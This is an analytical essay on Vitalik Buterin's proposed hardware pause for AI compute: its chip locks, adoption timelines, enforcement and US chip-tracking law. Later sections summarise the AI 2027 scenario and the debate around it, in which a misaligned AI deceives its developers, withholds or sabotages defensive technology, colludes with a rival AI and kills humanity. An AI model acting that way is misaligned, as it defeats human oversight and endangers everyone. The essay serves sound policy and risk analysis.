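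But a body can fail to sign without having decided anything. It might lose its secret key, run out of money, or be knocked offline by hackers, and any of these would stop the machines just as a refusal would. An attacker trying to shut down the world's AI needs to disable one body under Buterin's rule and two under the alternative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips without a valid license could still perform a basic set of safe actions. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider replacing approval by consensus with supermajorities, or letting existing rules last longer when the approvers disagree. Each of these changes makes an accidental stop less harmful or less likely, but gives up some of the simplicity that Buterin liked.

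### Why he thought it was a good design

Buterin thought the ability to pause hardware would do little harm to developers until someone used it. This is true of their computing bills but less true of politics, because a body that can stop every AI data center in the world can also threaten to do so, and it could start making demands in its first week.

His arguments about consumer hardware were better. The scheme would put no kill switches in people's laptops, and because it aims to cover only 90 to 99% of compute, nobody would have to force the last small country to join. He counted the nuisance of going online every week as a benefit, because ordinary owners would hate it and that would make it hard for politicians to extend the lock to their devices. The line between data-center machines and everything else is probably the closest he has come to the bright line he wanted in his 2024 interview.

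He also thought that controlling hardware would keep working as AI changed, a quality he found missing in SB-1047. SB-1047 needed a number that separates dangerous models from safe ones, and that number goes out of date whenever training gets cheaper. A general cut needs no such number, so it avoids this problem even if DeepSeek could train a leading model for $6 million, as in his example, though that would make hardware seem to matter less than before. The cut applies to models in use as well as models in training, so the shift in costs he saw in o1 would not get around it.

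In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a later proposal, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also describe a pause button, but theirs stops only training runs above a set amount of computation. This spares the public's existing AI services, which Buterin's switch would mostly turn off. They acknowledge that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, and propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it. Buterin's switch needs no panel, but it would disrupt much more, so a government that was unsure about a warning would probably find it easier to use theirs.

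In his most dramatic argument, he imagines a runaway superintelligent AI in a fast battle with the humans trying to stop it. He thinks cutting the available compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could easily decide who wins. The switch would then have a use separate from buying years for research. But it only works if the AI needs the locked machines and hasn't already got past the locks, which an AI at that level would have strong reason to attempt.

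Finally, he thought inspectors could check compliance at random, and that it would be harder to make exceptions to a technical lock than to a law. If governments simply order data centers to close, each can quietly exempt its own army. With device-independent signatures, an army's locked machines stop when everyone else's do. An army could still order machines without the lock, so the factories matter as much as the signatures. It is also unclear how much of this engineers can build today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that engineers have largely not examined the mechanisms that policy proposals rely on, and sorts 20 of them on a scale from ready to deploy to speculative.

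### The same limits for everyone

Governments were already regulating AI hardware in January 2025, mostly through export controls, which keep advanced chips from foreign rivals. Buterin thought these reflected an attitude of trusting one's own side and not the other. He objected in particular to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States race to a decisive lead in AI and then essentially force China to sign an agreement limiting its hardware. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. Both sides would cut corners while racing, and if the plan worked, one country would control everyone else's computing. If limits proved necessary, he wanted them to bind every country "on an equal footing", even though organizing such cooperation would be hard.

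Equal footing depends on who makes the lock as well as on equal rules. If American companies design the trusted chip, China has to believe it contains no hidden flaw that would let Washington turn off only Chinese machines, and the signatures can't prove that. One solution from Aarne and Petrie is for two rival blocs each to build a security processor to the same specification. Everything passes through both processors, and the device locks if their outputs differ. They advise against letting one bloc build the processor that governs the other's chips, since a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let the builder restrict those chips in unexpected ways. So the equal footing Buterin wants may be possible, but rivals would have to start working together on it well before any emergency.

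### A stopgap, and the arguments against slowing down

Buterin wrote that liability and the pause button both have holes and are "only temporary stopgaps", since what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop some years later. He saw them as a way to buy time for something more stable, by which he meant the defenses of d/acc. He listed three ways an AI might take over the world and matched each with a defense: cyber defense if it hacks our computers, biological defense if it makes a super-plague, and info defense if it persuades us to trust it or to distrust one another.

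Because the pause is temporary, it is consistent with his claim in the same essay that slowing technology down "cannot work forever". His other argument against slowing down, that whoever cheats will get ahead, is harder to reconcile with a pause. It applies from the first day, and a deep pause makes cheating more rewarding. Suppose a country secretly keeps machines that amount to 5% of today's world compute. That would make it a minor competitor today, but if all other countries combined fell to 1% of today's total, it would have five times as much compute as they do.

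Buterin replied, according to Coinlive, that cheating on a hardware pause is harder than cheating on other kinds. A defecting country would have to manufacture new machines, which takes months of preparation, whereas under a purely legal pause it could secretly flip a few switches. He agreed that the task was daunting but thought the same of almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI. His argument about cheating holds up reasonably well for a country that decides to cheat after the pause begins. It is weaker for one that had stockpiled unlocked machines for years, since everyone would know well in advance that a pause was possible.

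The proposal also raises the question of who would control the pause. Buterin warns in the essay that "the center is often itself the source of risk", and his examples come from COVID. He writes that research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic, and he faults the World Health Organization, the kind of major international body that he would ask to sign every week. He also wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that the good guys are in charge.

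The three bodies in Buterin's design could not read anyone's data, choose who gets to use AI, or keep the machines running for themselves. They could only stop everything, including the machines that they and their allies use, which is a far narrower power than that of the world government he feared in 2024. The scheme also asks less of its signers than most, since only one of the three has to be sensible for a justified pause to happen. But all three have to be sensible every week to avoid an unjustified pause, so Buterin has removed the assumption that the good guys are in charge from only half of the problem.

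Buterin's pause also requires more cooperation than he expects to find. Near the end of the essay, he writes that the world is becoming less cooperative and that powerful actors are pursuing their own or their tribe's interest more openly. Zvi doubted this, but if Buterin is right, it is a bad time to ask rival powers to give three bodies a veto over their most valuable machines. He hopes the internet, global finance and better collaboration tools will let people coordinate on a larger scale than before, but none of these has yet produced an agreement of this kind.

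Another difficulty is his estimate of what a pause is worth. He writes that the value of one or two years "should not be overstated", but almost certainly means "understated", since he goes on to claim that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. A pause would not by itself put anyone in wartime mode. It would also take away a tool he is counting on. He is optimistic partly because current and near-future AI can help people build other technologies faster, and much of that AI runs in the data centers that the pause would turn off. People working on vaccines and secure software would have an extra year or two, but would have to do much of the work without that AI.

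## How much time a compute cut would buy, and whether it could be enforced

Buterin hoped that a cut would give humanity one or two extra years. The actual delay would depend on how many of the world's chips have the lock when a body refuses to sign, and on how quickly developers learn to do the same work with the remaining chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, publishes growth rates that allow a rough estimate of both. Its usual unit is the H100 equivalent, meaning the computing power of one H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

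### How long the lock takes to spread

Manufacturers would add Buterin's lock to new machines, so at first most of the world's hardware would not have it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grows at the same rate, every new chip has the lock, and owners keep all their old chips running, the share of compute without a lock would fall to 40% after one year, 10% after about two and a half years, and 1% after about five. A refusal to sign could therefore cut compute by only 60% after the first year, and a 99% cut would take about five years of preparation.

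The growth rate is uncertain. Sales grew about 6-fold in 2023, and the installed total is still catching up with that surge. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025, and at that rate the lock would cover 90% of compute after 2.1 years and 99% after 4.2. Some evidence suggests that sales growth is slowing, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown is not statistically significant and thinks it may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Slower growth would lengthen the wait. Even at the faster rates, manufacturers would have to start installing the lock years before anyone needed it.

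A cap on data-center growth would make the wait much longer. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute without locks, and companies may add only 10 units a year, all with locks. If owners kept their old machines, 83% of the hardware would still have no lock after two years, and that share would take 90 years to fall to 10%. Anyone who wants both policies, as Buterin did by late 2026, would have to fit locks to chips that people already own or wait for those chips to wear out.

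The percentages also don't show how much hardware would stay on, because a lock built only into new chips can't turn off older ones. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that would reach about 37 million at the start of 2027. If every chip made from then on had the lock, a refusal in mid-2029 would cut compute by 90%, and one in early 2032 would cut it by 99%. Either would leave the same 37 million running, minus whatever had broken down by then.

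The unlocked chips would amount to 25 sites the size of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data center in November 2026, which had about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. During the pause, developers who gathered enough old chips in one place could repeat the largest training runs of 2026. A deeper cut would require updating old chips or ordering their owners to turn them off, and such an order would bring back the exemptions that Buterin wanted the hardware to prevent.

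All the main chip designers would have to take part as well. Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to Google and Amazon. If only Nvidia installed the lock, a refusal could not cut compute by much more than 60%, however long everyone waited.

### How quickly better methods make up for the cut

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers get the same result with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a cut shuts down 90% of chips, effective compute returns to its old level once methods become ten times as efficient. After a 99% cut, methods must become a hundred times as efficient. The table shows how long this takes at a steady rate of improvement.

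| Cut in physical compute | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold a year | Methods improve 3-fold every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 8.4 years |

The rate of algorithmic progress isn't settled, and 3-fold a year is a cautious assumption. The prices customers pay give some support for the faster rate. Epoch AI found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better chips explain some of this, since Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year. Dividing 9 by 1.49 leaves a fall of about 6-fold a year. This is still an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress, because it includes any fall in profit margins and concerns running models instead of training them. The 900-fold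 figure is a poor guide to progress in general, since it comes from the performance levels where prices fell fastest.

The two ends of Buterin's 90 to 99% range would have quite different effects. After a 99% cut, effective compute would stay below its old level for the full two years, reaching 9% of that level with 3-fold progress a year and 36% with 6-fold progress. After a 90% cut, it would be back to 90% of its old level in two years with 3-fold progress. With 6-fold progress, it would pass its old level after about fifteen months and reach 3.6 times that level by the end of the two years.

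But methods would probably improve more slowly during a cut. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Some ideas help only in large models, so a team limited to small experiments may discard good ideas and pursue bad ones. Researchers would also lose much of the AI help they now use to write code and run experiments. Buterin adds that quality depends on compute most heavily in the early versions of a new approach, which suggests that a cut would delay new kinds of AI more than refinements of existing ones.

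The slowdown may be smaller, because scarce hardware gives researchers a strong incentive to work on efficiency and companies could protect research by turning customers away. Nobody has observed a cut of this size, so the right-hand column of the table, which assumes that progress runs at half speed, only illustrates how much a slowdown would matter. At that speed, the effect of even a 90% cut would last well beyond the two years that Buterin had in mind.

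### The delay that remains after the pause

The time in the table differs from the delay before a dangerous AI appears, because the chips come back on when the pause ends. If installed hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold a year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. Suppose governments hold a 90% cut for two years, while factories keep making chips and companies store them.

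When the pause ends, companies have about 6 times as much hardware as when it began and methods that are 9 times as efficient, exactly what they would have had without a pause. A dangerous capability that was one year away when the pause began therefore arrives about a year late, but one that was two years away arrives on time. In the second case, the people building defenses gain nothing and lose most of their AI tools for two years.

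Slower research improves this result somewhat. If the cut holds methods to a 3-fold improvement over the two years instead of 9-fold, developers end the pause a factor of three behind and need six or seven months to catch up. It would help more if governments limited chip production during the pause or turned the stored chips on gradually.

So a short pause works best against a danger that is very close. This fits Buterin's plan to use it at a critical period, but it leaves little room for error in timing. A government may get almost no lasting delay if it acts two years too early, and if it acts even slightly too late, somebody will already have trained the AI.

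### From a supercomputer to a laptop

Buterin expected laptops to catch up with today's supercomputers in about five years. Whether he was right depends on whether he meant training a model or running one.

In February 2025, the largest known AI data center was Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If a laptop is a twentieth as fast as one H100, the data center is 4 million times as fast as the laptop. For a laptop to match it at training within five years, hardware and methods together would have to improve about 21-fold every year. If laptops improve as quickly as data-center chips do per dollar, better hardware would supply a factor of 1.49 each year, and better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 14.

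That is much faster than either rate in the table. The laptop would take about ten years to catch up if methods improve 3-fold a year, and about seven if they improve 6-fold. Buterin's estimate of five years is therefore probably too short for training. This helps his plan, because the distinction between industrial and consumer hardware should easily last through a pause of one or two years.

Running a finished model takes far less hardware. If one copy needs 16 data-center chips, the gap between those chips and the laptop is 320-fold. That gap closes in a little under four years at the slower rate and in about two years and seven months at the faster one. Laptops also have much less memory than data-center machines, which could add to the wait. Even so, five years looks reasonable for running a model, and may be too long.

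Developers can shorten the wait further through distillation, in which they train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). The teacher answers a great many questions, and the student learns to produce similar answers. The student can reach much of the teacher's ability with a small part of the computation, because the teacher's developer has already done the long calculation that produced that ability. A laptop therefore doesn't have to repeat the work of Colossus 1 to run a student that learned from a model trained there.

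During a pause, the abilities of existing models would therefore keep spreading to smaller machines. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trail closed models by six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. A two-year pause would last more than three times that long. The gap would probably widen, since the developers of open models would lose data centers too, but planners should still expect the public to have models close to the best pre-pause ones by the end of the pause.

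Distillation also makes an early pause more valuable, because student models learn mainly what their teacher models can already do. If the cut comes before anyone has trained a dangerous model, there is no teacher to distill from, and someone with a laptop is left with the seven- or ten-year route. If the cut comes afterwards and the model leaks, the wait could be three or four years, or less.

### What engineers have built

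In December 2026, tools for finding chips were much closer to use than tools for stopping them. Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures was still a sketch. Researchers had worked out licensing locks and similar chip mechanisms in much more detail, but mostly as designs.

Location checks are more developed because of smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but by one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about a study of ways to locate the chips. Feldgoise and his colleagues assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical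 inspections and one kind of geolocation, which times signals to and from the chip, met all four criteria.

The timing method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Measurements from servers in other places narrow down its location. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it can't seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had concluded that developers could implement this method cheaply with software alone.

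The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and the timing method. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar, though Feldgoise still recommended them as a follow-up. The simulations don't show that the timing method would withstand a determined government.

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes it as mostly voluntary at that stage. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The requirement covers more than 100,000 chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Even if each chip had the computing power of three H100s, they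 would equal only 2% of the world's compute in January 2026.

Nvidia's location-verification tool has several weaknesses. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and that nobody outside the company has checked its figures. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on the two newest generations of chips. According to CSET, the timing method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, which isn't enough to tell neighboring data centers apart. The method also can't show who is using a chip.

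Some of these weaknesses matter less for a pause than for export controls. An official looking for smuggled chips needs to know which building holds them and who rents them. During a pause, all large sites are supposed to be off, so an inspector who knows that thousands of chips are within 20 miles can look for the building drawing a lot of power.

Tampering matters more. A well-funded adversary could fake a chip's location, for example by extracting its secret key and answering from a decoy device in a permitted country. Smugglers do this kind of thing for profit, but a pause lock would have to resist governments that think their survival depends on AI and that would own the chips and have years to take them apart. The owner of a chip with a broken lock would have no reason to reveal it, because the chip would behave normally until someone refused to sign. The three bodies could partly address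 this with drills, delaying a signature by an hour while inspectors checked that the machines stopped.

### Chips made outside the scheme

Smuggling is a smaller problem for Buterin's design than for export controls, because his lock works the same way everywhere. A locked chip smuggled into China would stop at the same time as one in Texas. The design would not stop chips from a factory that never installed the lock.

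China already makes such chips in large numbers. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new chip rules. At that pace it would ship about 1.1 million in a year. Growth of 2.5-fold would add about 22 million H100 equivalents worldwide in 2026. If each Huawei chip matches an H100, which is probably generous, Huawei would supply about 5% of that new compute. A 90% cut could therefore succeed even if it left out China's factories, but a 99% cut would have to cover them.

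The former congressman worries that new rules would increase this share. In 1998, he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He expects customers to avoid American chips too if Congress adds tracking. A pause lock would give them an even stronger reason to do so, since a tracker only reports where a chip is, while a lock could shut down the buyer's whole business. Buyers would have much less reason to switch if every country's manufacturers installed the same lock, which is another reason a pause has to bind everyone equally.

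The researcher Will Depue recently found that trained models keep traces of their pseudorandom starting values, which might help expose cheating. Developers fill a model with these values before training, and how a chip generates them depends on its design. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* describes how he exactly matched 445 rows of values in a DeepSeek model using one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to China the United States restricts, and got no match with an older H100. He found signs of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, and his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

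The traces show that Chinese developers used hardware that the controls were meant to keep from them, but they don't prove smuggling, because the companies might have rented those chips abroad. If used to police a pause, the method would miss models trained in secret, because it needs a model's parameters and the developer would not publish them.

### What American law would require

The main US proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs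 on Nvidia*). Both chambers still had to pass that package, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which rests only on conversations. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes his account more believable.

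The bill's requirements are modest, at least in the version the committee approved. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert who quotes the bill's text in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department may choose among several kinds of check, including audits and timing signals. The checks would be required within a year of enactment; an earlier draft allowed 180 days. Commerce would have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until about four years after enactment.

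If the bill became law in December 2026, the last of those deadlines would fall at the end of 2030. The bill is meant to detect diversion, so the stronger mechanisms might not include a way to stop chips. If they did, and every new chip in the world had them from then on, a 90% cut would become possible in mid-2033 and a 99% cut at the end of 2035, assuming 2.5-fold annual growth. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists faster options for checking chips, which governments could put in place in about a year.

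Two of Rehman's complaints about the bill matter for a pause. First, the bill allows "periodic" audits, and an owner who knows the date can move chips out of the building beforehand. Buterin relied on random inspections instead. Second, the bill lets Commerce record the location and user of every exported advanced chip but doesn't require it to. Negotiators of a later treaty would need that record to know how many chips they should find.

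The bill applies only to chips that go to foreign countries, so it leaves out every chip that stays in the United States, including any that the American military uses. Buterin feared that a safety law would exempt its own government's army, and this one does so because it is an export rule. Commerce must also consult the Secretary of Defense, among other officials, about the requirement. Engineers may learn from the bill how to build checks that are hard to fool, but it does not subject the United States itself to a lock.

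### Whether a pause needs military force

In January 2025, a critic called Buterin's proposed pause naive. The critic thought that it would need military enforcement, which "clearly won't happen", and that even a moderate slowdown was unlikely. Coinlive's account, which comes from the crypto news outlet PANews, does not name the critic. Buterin argued in reply that a cheating country would need months to manufacture new machines.

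Some of the evidence supports him. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a country that started one on the first day of the pause would finish it around the time the pause ended. But the pause would also leave existing data centers idle, with their power and cooling in place, and a country that wanted to cheat would only need unlocked chips to put in them.

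This makes Buterin's reply much weaker for a country that already produces unlocked chips. China would not need months of preparation, because Huawei's factories are running now. He assumes that every major producer has joined before the pause begins, but does not say what would make one join. Bostrom, in 2002, was willing to use force against states that refused to join his restrictions, whereas Buterin relies on equal treatment and on each government's fear of what the others might build.

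A 90% cut without China would be possible in theory, but other countries would have little reason to accept it. Suppose Huawei's chips made up 5% of the world's compute when the pause began. A 90% cut leaves 10% running, so China would go from a small share to at least half of the AI compute still in use. The United States would be unlikely to turn off its own data centers on those terms. Either China's factories would have to install the lock years in advance, or someone would have to be prepared to stop them by force, which the critic said nobody would do.

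## July 2025: the argument that defenses could hold even against superintelligence

Six months after describing the pause button, Buterin (2025) argued in *My response to AI 2027* that the defenses it was meant to give people time to build might hold even against superintelligence. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI kills everyone in 2030, which he thought would be much harder than *AI 2027* assumes.

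AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. By September 2027 its best model is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend, and is secretly working against them. Researchers raise the alarm, but China is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using the model. The model designs a superintelligent successor to serve the model's goals. Politicians and generals come to depend on the successor's advice, and it makes a deal with China's misaligned AI to replace both AIs with a joint system called Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray once they have infected almost everyone, and sends drones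 after the survivors. In a second ending, the committee slows down and humanity survives, with a small group controlling its future.

### The step that Buterin disputed

Most critics of the scenario thought its timeline was too fast. Buterin also expected superhuman AI later than 2027, but he set aside both that debate and the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he argued that a world with medicine that good should be able to protect people from germs.

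He often agreed with critics that nobody could install his defenses in today's world within a few years. But he argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

He also argued that defenses only need to make an attack likely to fail at least in part, because an AI that already holds a powerful position would then have a strong reason not to try. AI 2027 gives this some support, since Consensus-1 waits a long time before attacking to be surer of winning. But it gathers more power while it waits, so this kind of deterrence may only postpone the attack.

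In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk, and answered it point by point. He granted that real events would probably be messier than one clean strike, and said he and his coauthors had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He still thought humanity's position would be grim, because the AI would be both more skilled and in a stronger position.

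### Biological attack

Buterin listed defenses already under development that the scenario leaves out. He guessed that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, that immediate detection and quarantine could cut it another 3-fold, and that a simple boost to the immune defenses of the airways could cut it another 1.5-fold. Together these would cut spread 18-fold, within his overall estimate of 10 to 20. He concluded that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could still spread.

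One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, so an outbreak would not grow, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. His claim about measles therefore holds only in the upper part of his range, and the three factors are guesses. An AI could also design something more contagious than measles.

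Buterin's argument about detection is stronger. Standard PCR tests detect only the sequences their makers already know to look for. He wanted monitors that read whatever viral sequences are in the environment, including new ones. The attack in the scenario requires a dozen infections to reach almost everyone before anybody notices, which is hard to believe if there are enough monitors.

He went much further for the technology of 2030, imagining filters inside the nose and lungs and a wearable device that prints and injects treatments as new infections appear. He admitted that his biological defenses do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones, which appear in the scenario from 2029, or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). But he argued that neither could produce a sudden, clean victory.

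Kokotajlo accepted that countermeasures might prevent instant defeat, but he did not accept that they would prevent eventual defeat. He wrote that even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots from factories in both the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that Buterin's answer is to keep any single AI from controlling all the armed forces, but he doubted that American police forces with their own AI could compete with the national military.

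A commenter called Viliam expected that less than 1% of people would have prepared. He thought an AI could make preparation unfashionable, list the people who prepared anyway, and kill them by other means. He also suggested it might sell filters that stop every virus except its own. Ordinary filters trap particles largely by size, so that would be difficult, but an AI that sold filters could easily make the list.

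### Hacking and persuasion

Biological defenses are of little use if the attacker controls whoever operates them. Buterin therefore named three conditions for success:

- Local authorities run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's defenses at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

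He thought governments might keep security local or might get lazy and all rely on one supplier, depending on choices made over the next few years. He spent more time on hacking and persuasion because he thought pessimists had given up on both too easily.

On hacking, he repeated his view from the 2024 interview that developers with good enough tools will find their own bugs before release. He also cited a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is weak evidence because it came from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. He expected some bugs to survive because human intentions are hard to specify and companies prefer new features to security in less important software. But he thought neither reason applied to whether an attacker can take over the systems that keep people alive. He acknowledged that many experts are less optimistic.

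He also pointed to the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a human. If they can't write code without such flaws, he argued, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. His argument leaves out the possibility that the copies could write secure code but choose not to write it for us.

To defend against persuasion, he wanted a more fragmented internet and an AI on each person's own device that is loyal to that person. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less superintelligent AI to help them analyze its messages. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Getting everyone to use such a tool by 2027 would be very hard, so he suggested starting with politicians, civil servants and key programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs.

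The scenario doesn't rely on superhuman persuasion, though. In a note, AI 2027 expresses uncertainty about whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything, and says the plot would work if the AI were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The AI wins trust with excellent advice and with evidence for what officials already want to believe. A tool that flags manipulative messages would therefore catch little. It would have to convince officials that their most useful adviser has hidden goals, which OpenBrain's own safety researchers try and fail to do.

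Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, replied in the thread without having read the essay. He asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk people out of delusions they developed while using chatbots. He added that even after COVID, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in fast defenses. Yudkowsky was objecting to Buterin's forecast of what people will do, and his objection fits Buterin's own complaint in 2023 that nobody was taking cheap steps against pandemics on the scale he wanted.

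### Who controls the AIs that run the defenses

The most damaging reply concerned the loyal AI that Buterin wanted everyone to have. Kokotajlo wrote that in the ending where everyone dies, humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally that all the defensive technology in the scenario would come from AIs, and the best of them are allied with each other. If a defense threatened their plans, they could produce a bad version of it or not invent it at all.

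This also answers Buterin's complaint about the cures for cancer and aging. Kokotajlo saw no contradiction between excellent medicine and weak defenses if the same misaligned AIs are responsible for both. He imagined that the leading companies would buy, join or crush their competitors during 2028, but he admitted that the race ending hardly discusses this. Buterin had found a gap in the published story, but in Kokotajlo's explanation no second-strongest AI remains to install the filters.

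Tom Davidson, who was more optimistic, doubted that an AI could hold back good defenses without anyone noticing. OpenBrain's employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to withhold ideas again.

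Kokotajlo replied that if people worried about OpenAI's power listed reforms it should fund, the company would probably be doing none of the top ten, but this would not produce a consensus that it is evil. An AI could likewise fund impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Finnveden thought the outcome depended on who was pressing for the defenses. If everyone at OpenBrain wanted them, it would be more like all of government and civil society pressuring OpenAI, which he thought would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but he expected OpenBrain's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to doubt it.

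Several rival AIs would help only if they did not join forces. Finnveden expected misaligned AIs to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would not make a deal with humans instead, since any one of them could betray the others and humans can back their promises with law. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans could neither enforce a deal with a superintelligence nor check that it was genuine. Finnveden favored offering deals anyway but thought people were unlikely to offer enough. On any of these views, Buterin's plan works much better if at least one leading AI is trustworthy and people can tell which one it is. Eli Lifland, a coauthor of the scenario, thought it mattered more whether humans could learn to evaluate an AI's loyalty by 2028 than whether they could build a loyal one.

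### How large a lead is too large

Much of the dispute is over facts about speed. Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly AI could prepare countermeasures in time against any particular attack, but he thought a six-month lead would probably be too big to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

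Davidson thought a six-month lead mattered little, because attackers also need years to build physical things on a large scale. The scenario's dates support both men. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so at that pace a six-month lead equals about 26 years of research. But superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. A friendly rival six months behind would reach superintelligence in mid-2028 and have about two years to install defenses, unless the leader had already absorbed or sabotaged it.

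Buterin accepted that defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. In the worst case he described in his earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, somebody makes a sudden breakthrough, such as nanotechnology or a much better algorithm, and uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. So he and Kokotajlo largely agree about when defense fails, but differ about how likely that situation is. Evidence on the gaps between companies, and on how quickly people adopt defenses, could change either man's mind.

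### The reply that a superintelligence would choose another method

Demski also objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any specific plan humans can think of. This objection applies to every list of defenses, so evidence about filters or software could not settle it. The scenario's writers had already made a similar point, comparing predicting a superintelligence to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. They said they had chosen specific actions only to be concrete. If they are right, evidence that the bioweapon would fail is only weak evidence that people would survive.

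But the reply goes too far if it means that defenses never matter. A strong chess player still loses from a bad enough position, and Buterin wanted to use defenses to put a superintelligent attacker in a worse position. How much ability it takes to overcome good defenses is a factual question, although nobody can test it against a superintelligence in advance.

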